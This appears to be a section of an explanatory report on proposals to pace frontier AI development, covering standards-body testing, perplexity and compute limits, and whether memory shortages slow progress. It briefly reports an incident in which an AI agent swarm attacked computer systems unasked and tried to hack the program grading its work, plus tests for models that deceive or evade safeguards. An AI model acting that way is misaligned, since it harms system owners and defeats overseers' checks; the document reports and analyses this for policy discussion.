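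The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. Any model above the thresholds, open or closed and from any country, would count as a frontier model. At first, its developer would voluntarily share it for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, and signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own secret ones so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

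A 30-day review would do little to slow development in ordinary times, because a laboratory can train its next model while the standards body tests the current one. Each release would come at most a month later, and the number of releases per year wouldn't fall. A review could also prevent a release altogether. If the situation became serious enough, Hassabis wrote, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He didn't say what would trigger this, how much the laboratories would slow down or what would happen to one that refused.

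Amodei's September essay is more urgent. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help with this step, because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

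Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first step, which lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises but doesn't slow the company down. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation, with a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but just asserts it. If that assumption is wrong, a moderate slowdown could be too little.

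Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers set limits using the loss from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

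Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed the idea and published the company's own loss curve, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the Epoch index, as they appear to be, the difference is nearly a year and a half of progress at the recent trend of 15.5 points a year. Companies that had to stop at a given loss could still make gains of that kind.

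The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, considered a simple version of the proposal in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI. Companies could cheat, for example by building a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit, while being almost as useful as a normal one.

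Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies could use the rest for safety research. Someone would have to decide which projects are capability work and which are safety research, and Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability work so that companies couldn't avoid the limit by relabeling their projects.

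If Congress passes it, the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which may be too late, because Amodei expects some of the dangers he describes within 6 to 12 months.

Voluntary limits could start sooner, but they leave the decisions to companies with a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that when Amodei proposed slowing down, Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public. A limit that held every company at its current position would preserve Anthropic's lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind by Karpf's account, still responded favorably, so they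 can't have seen the proposal as simply an attempt to keep them behind.

According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, told the Financial Times that capabilities must not outrun safety and that Amodei's proposal was worth considering. But two of his colleagues, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, argued that companies could safely keep building more capable models if they designed them so that people could follow their reasoning. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) summarizes its case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On that view, a deliberate slowdown has no long-run downside, presumably because it prevents accidents that would set AI back.

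### Shortages as guardrails

All these proposals would slow some things and not others, but a memory shortage raises the price of memory for everyone. A hospital that wants to run a harmless model pays as much for memory as a laboratory training a dangerous one, and the laboratory is more likely to be able to afford it.

The events of 2026 also count against the idea that shortages act as guardrails. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. This incident and the acceleration he says began in the summer both happened while memory makers were turning customers away.

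The shortage might have prevented something worse, because with more chips OpenAI could have run a bigger swarm or trained the more capable agents sooner. But limiting chips doesn't stop companies from finding better ways to use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute, because a large part of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

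A shortage could be more helpful after a laboratory builds AGI. The laboratory would need a lot of memory to run millions of copies, so scarce memory would force it to deploy the system gradually. This would resemble the pause before full deployment that Bostrom recommends. If the shortage lasts until 2030, it could coincide roughly with the arrival of AGI in Hassabis's latest forecast. But the laboratory would choose who got the first copies. It could use them for AI research, which Amodei's speed limit is meant to control, and make everyone else wait.

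### How much time slower growth gains

Suppose a laboratory's compute would grow fourfold a year with plentiful chips, about the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, but shortages limit growth to 2.5-fold a year for three years. The table shows what happens if growth then returns to fourfold a year, or if the laboratory catches up completely within a year.

| Years from the start | No slowdown | Slowdown, then normal growth | Slowdown, then full catch-up |
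|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 64 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 256 | 62.5 | 256 |

After three years, the laboratory has 15.6 times its original compute, a quarter of what it would otherwise have had. It would otherwise have reached 15.6 times in just under two years, so it is about one year behind.

It is probably less far behind in what its models can do. If methods become six times as efficient each year regardless of how many chips researchers have, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (2.5 × 6) instead of 24-fold (4 × 6). After three years, the slowdown has delayed progress by a little over five months. If progress in methods depends entirely on chips, the delay is the full year.

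The memory shortage alone adds much less time, because electricity or packaging would limit the supply of chips anyway. The previous section's estimates ranged from five weeks to about three and a half months. Five weeks is only slightly longer than the 30-day review that Hassabis wants before each release. But specialists would spend that review testing a finished model for particular dangers, while a delay in the supply of chips doesn't require anyone to test anything.

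### When supply recovers

The table's last column illustrates a common argument against slowing AI. In the fourth year the laboratory's compute grows 16-fold, its normal growth over two years. Bostrom warns that if hardware and methods continue to improve during a pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends. He thinks this could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between.

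Whether this is a problem depends on how long safety work takes. Suppose every fourfold increase in compute produces a new generation of models, and researchers need eight months to find a generation's main faults. At the normal rate, a generation arrives every 12 months, so they finish four months before the next one. During the catch-up, a generation arrives every six months, so they are still studying one when the next appears.

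The argument applies less to a memory shortage than to a pause in training. Chip factories keep working during a pause, so companies could have an enormous stock of processors ready when it ended, but nobody can finish those processors during a memory shortage. Other things can still pile up, including power connections, empty data centers and money. Untested ideas can too, if Hassabis is right that researchers need large experiments to learn which methods work. A laboratory that suddenly got plenty of chips could work through several years of postponed experiments at once.

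Memory makers are also unlikely to end the shortage quickly, because new factories take years to build. For compute to grow 16-fold in a year, packaging and electricity supplies would have to keep up too. But if the makers build too many factories, as they have before, memory supply could recover faster than they now intend.

Another reply is that a jump only takes AI to where it would have been anyway. In the table, the laboratory has 256 units after four years with or without the slowdown, but with it the world has had three years of less powerful AI. Someone who worries about how powerful AI is should still prefer the slowdown, though someone more concerned with how fast it changes might not, because the laboratory does two years' growth in the fourth year, when the models are most powerful.

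People who slow AI on purpose can try to avoid the jump by easing the limits gradually. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would cross one limit at a time, and only after reaching a safety milestone. But a limit on one kind of progress can lead to a jump in another. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or spend the time finding better ways to train. When the limit was lifted, they would apply those methods to bigger models.

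### Who bears the cost

Scarce memory mainly slows the people who can't pay for it. The richest laboratories seem to have been getting a larger share of the chips, while university researchers and small safety organizations bid for them with far less money. Hassabis's framework would have the opposite effect, because it exempts models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities.

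Safety researchers inside the big companies may suffer too. Suppose a safety team uses 10 units of compute a month and expects a dangerous capability to arrive in 36 months, which gives it 360 units before then. If a shortage delays the capability by three months but cuts the team's compute by 20 percent, the team has 39 months at 8 units each, or 312 in total, so it can run fewer experiments despite the extra time. With a three-month delay, any cut of more than about 8 percent would reduce the team's total compute. The researchers would still have three more months to think, which may matter more than compute for some kinds of safety work.

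The rule that Westover and Sheffield propose would prevent this. It would exempt safety work from the limit so that companies can use their remaining compute to make AI safer. A company under that rule could move 20 units of compute from capability research to its safety team, whereas a company short of memory has no spare units to give.

Secrecy slows a company's competitors, and companies evidently believe this. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reason to doubt the laboratory staff who told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because Anthropic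 would have had little reason to hide information its competitors already had.

The same redactions kept the public from checking METR's conclusions. METR could publish its overall judgment of the risk and describe in general terms what Anthropic had removed, which is much better than publishing nothing. But it wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers who might have interpreted it differently can't see it. A secret that slows a competitor by a few months can therefore keep governments and outside scientists from learning about a danger for just as long.

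Secrecy also makes it harder to slow down by agreement. Companies can't keep to a common limit on pretraining loss unless they disclose their loss or let someone check it. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published its own curve the following month. If companies keep sharing such figures, secrecy will delay them less, but they will have a better chance of agreeing to slow down deliberately.

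### Whether anyone has used the time

In his July essay, Hassabis wrote that people could deal with the technical risks of AI only if they gave themselves time and space. "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that," he added. Six months earlier he had told Semafor that slower progress might be a good thing, and the memory shortage had lasted the whole time since. He had a reason to stress the problem, because he wanted support for a new standards body, but he also ran one of the laboratories he was criticizing.

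Companies and governments did more in the following months. 凤凰网 reported that DeepMind opened an institute in September, with Hassabis as one of its leaders, to study how AGI will affect society, the economy and human well-being. He had said in January that people needed time to think about these questions, among others. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The White House also took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei said he acted because of the OpenAI incident and the faster pace of AI, so alarm at that pace seems to have led to more safety work than any time gained from the shortage did.

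At least one safety problem got worse during the shortage. Shah and Dragan saw a worrying decline in how well people could follow the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and suggested that competition might weaken companies' incentive to fix it. A company short of chips still faces that competition, and may be more tempted to give up readable reasoning if that saves compute.

Better evidence would come from the companies reporting how they use their compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track this, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. It also gives a first snapshot of its own figures. It would take a series of snapshots to show whether safety research got a larger share of Anthropic's chips as memory became scarce, and comparable figures from OpenAI and Google would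 make the evidence stronger.
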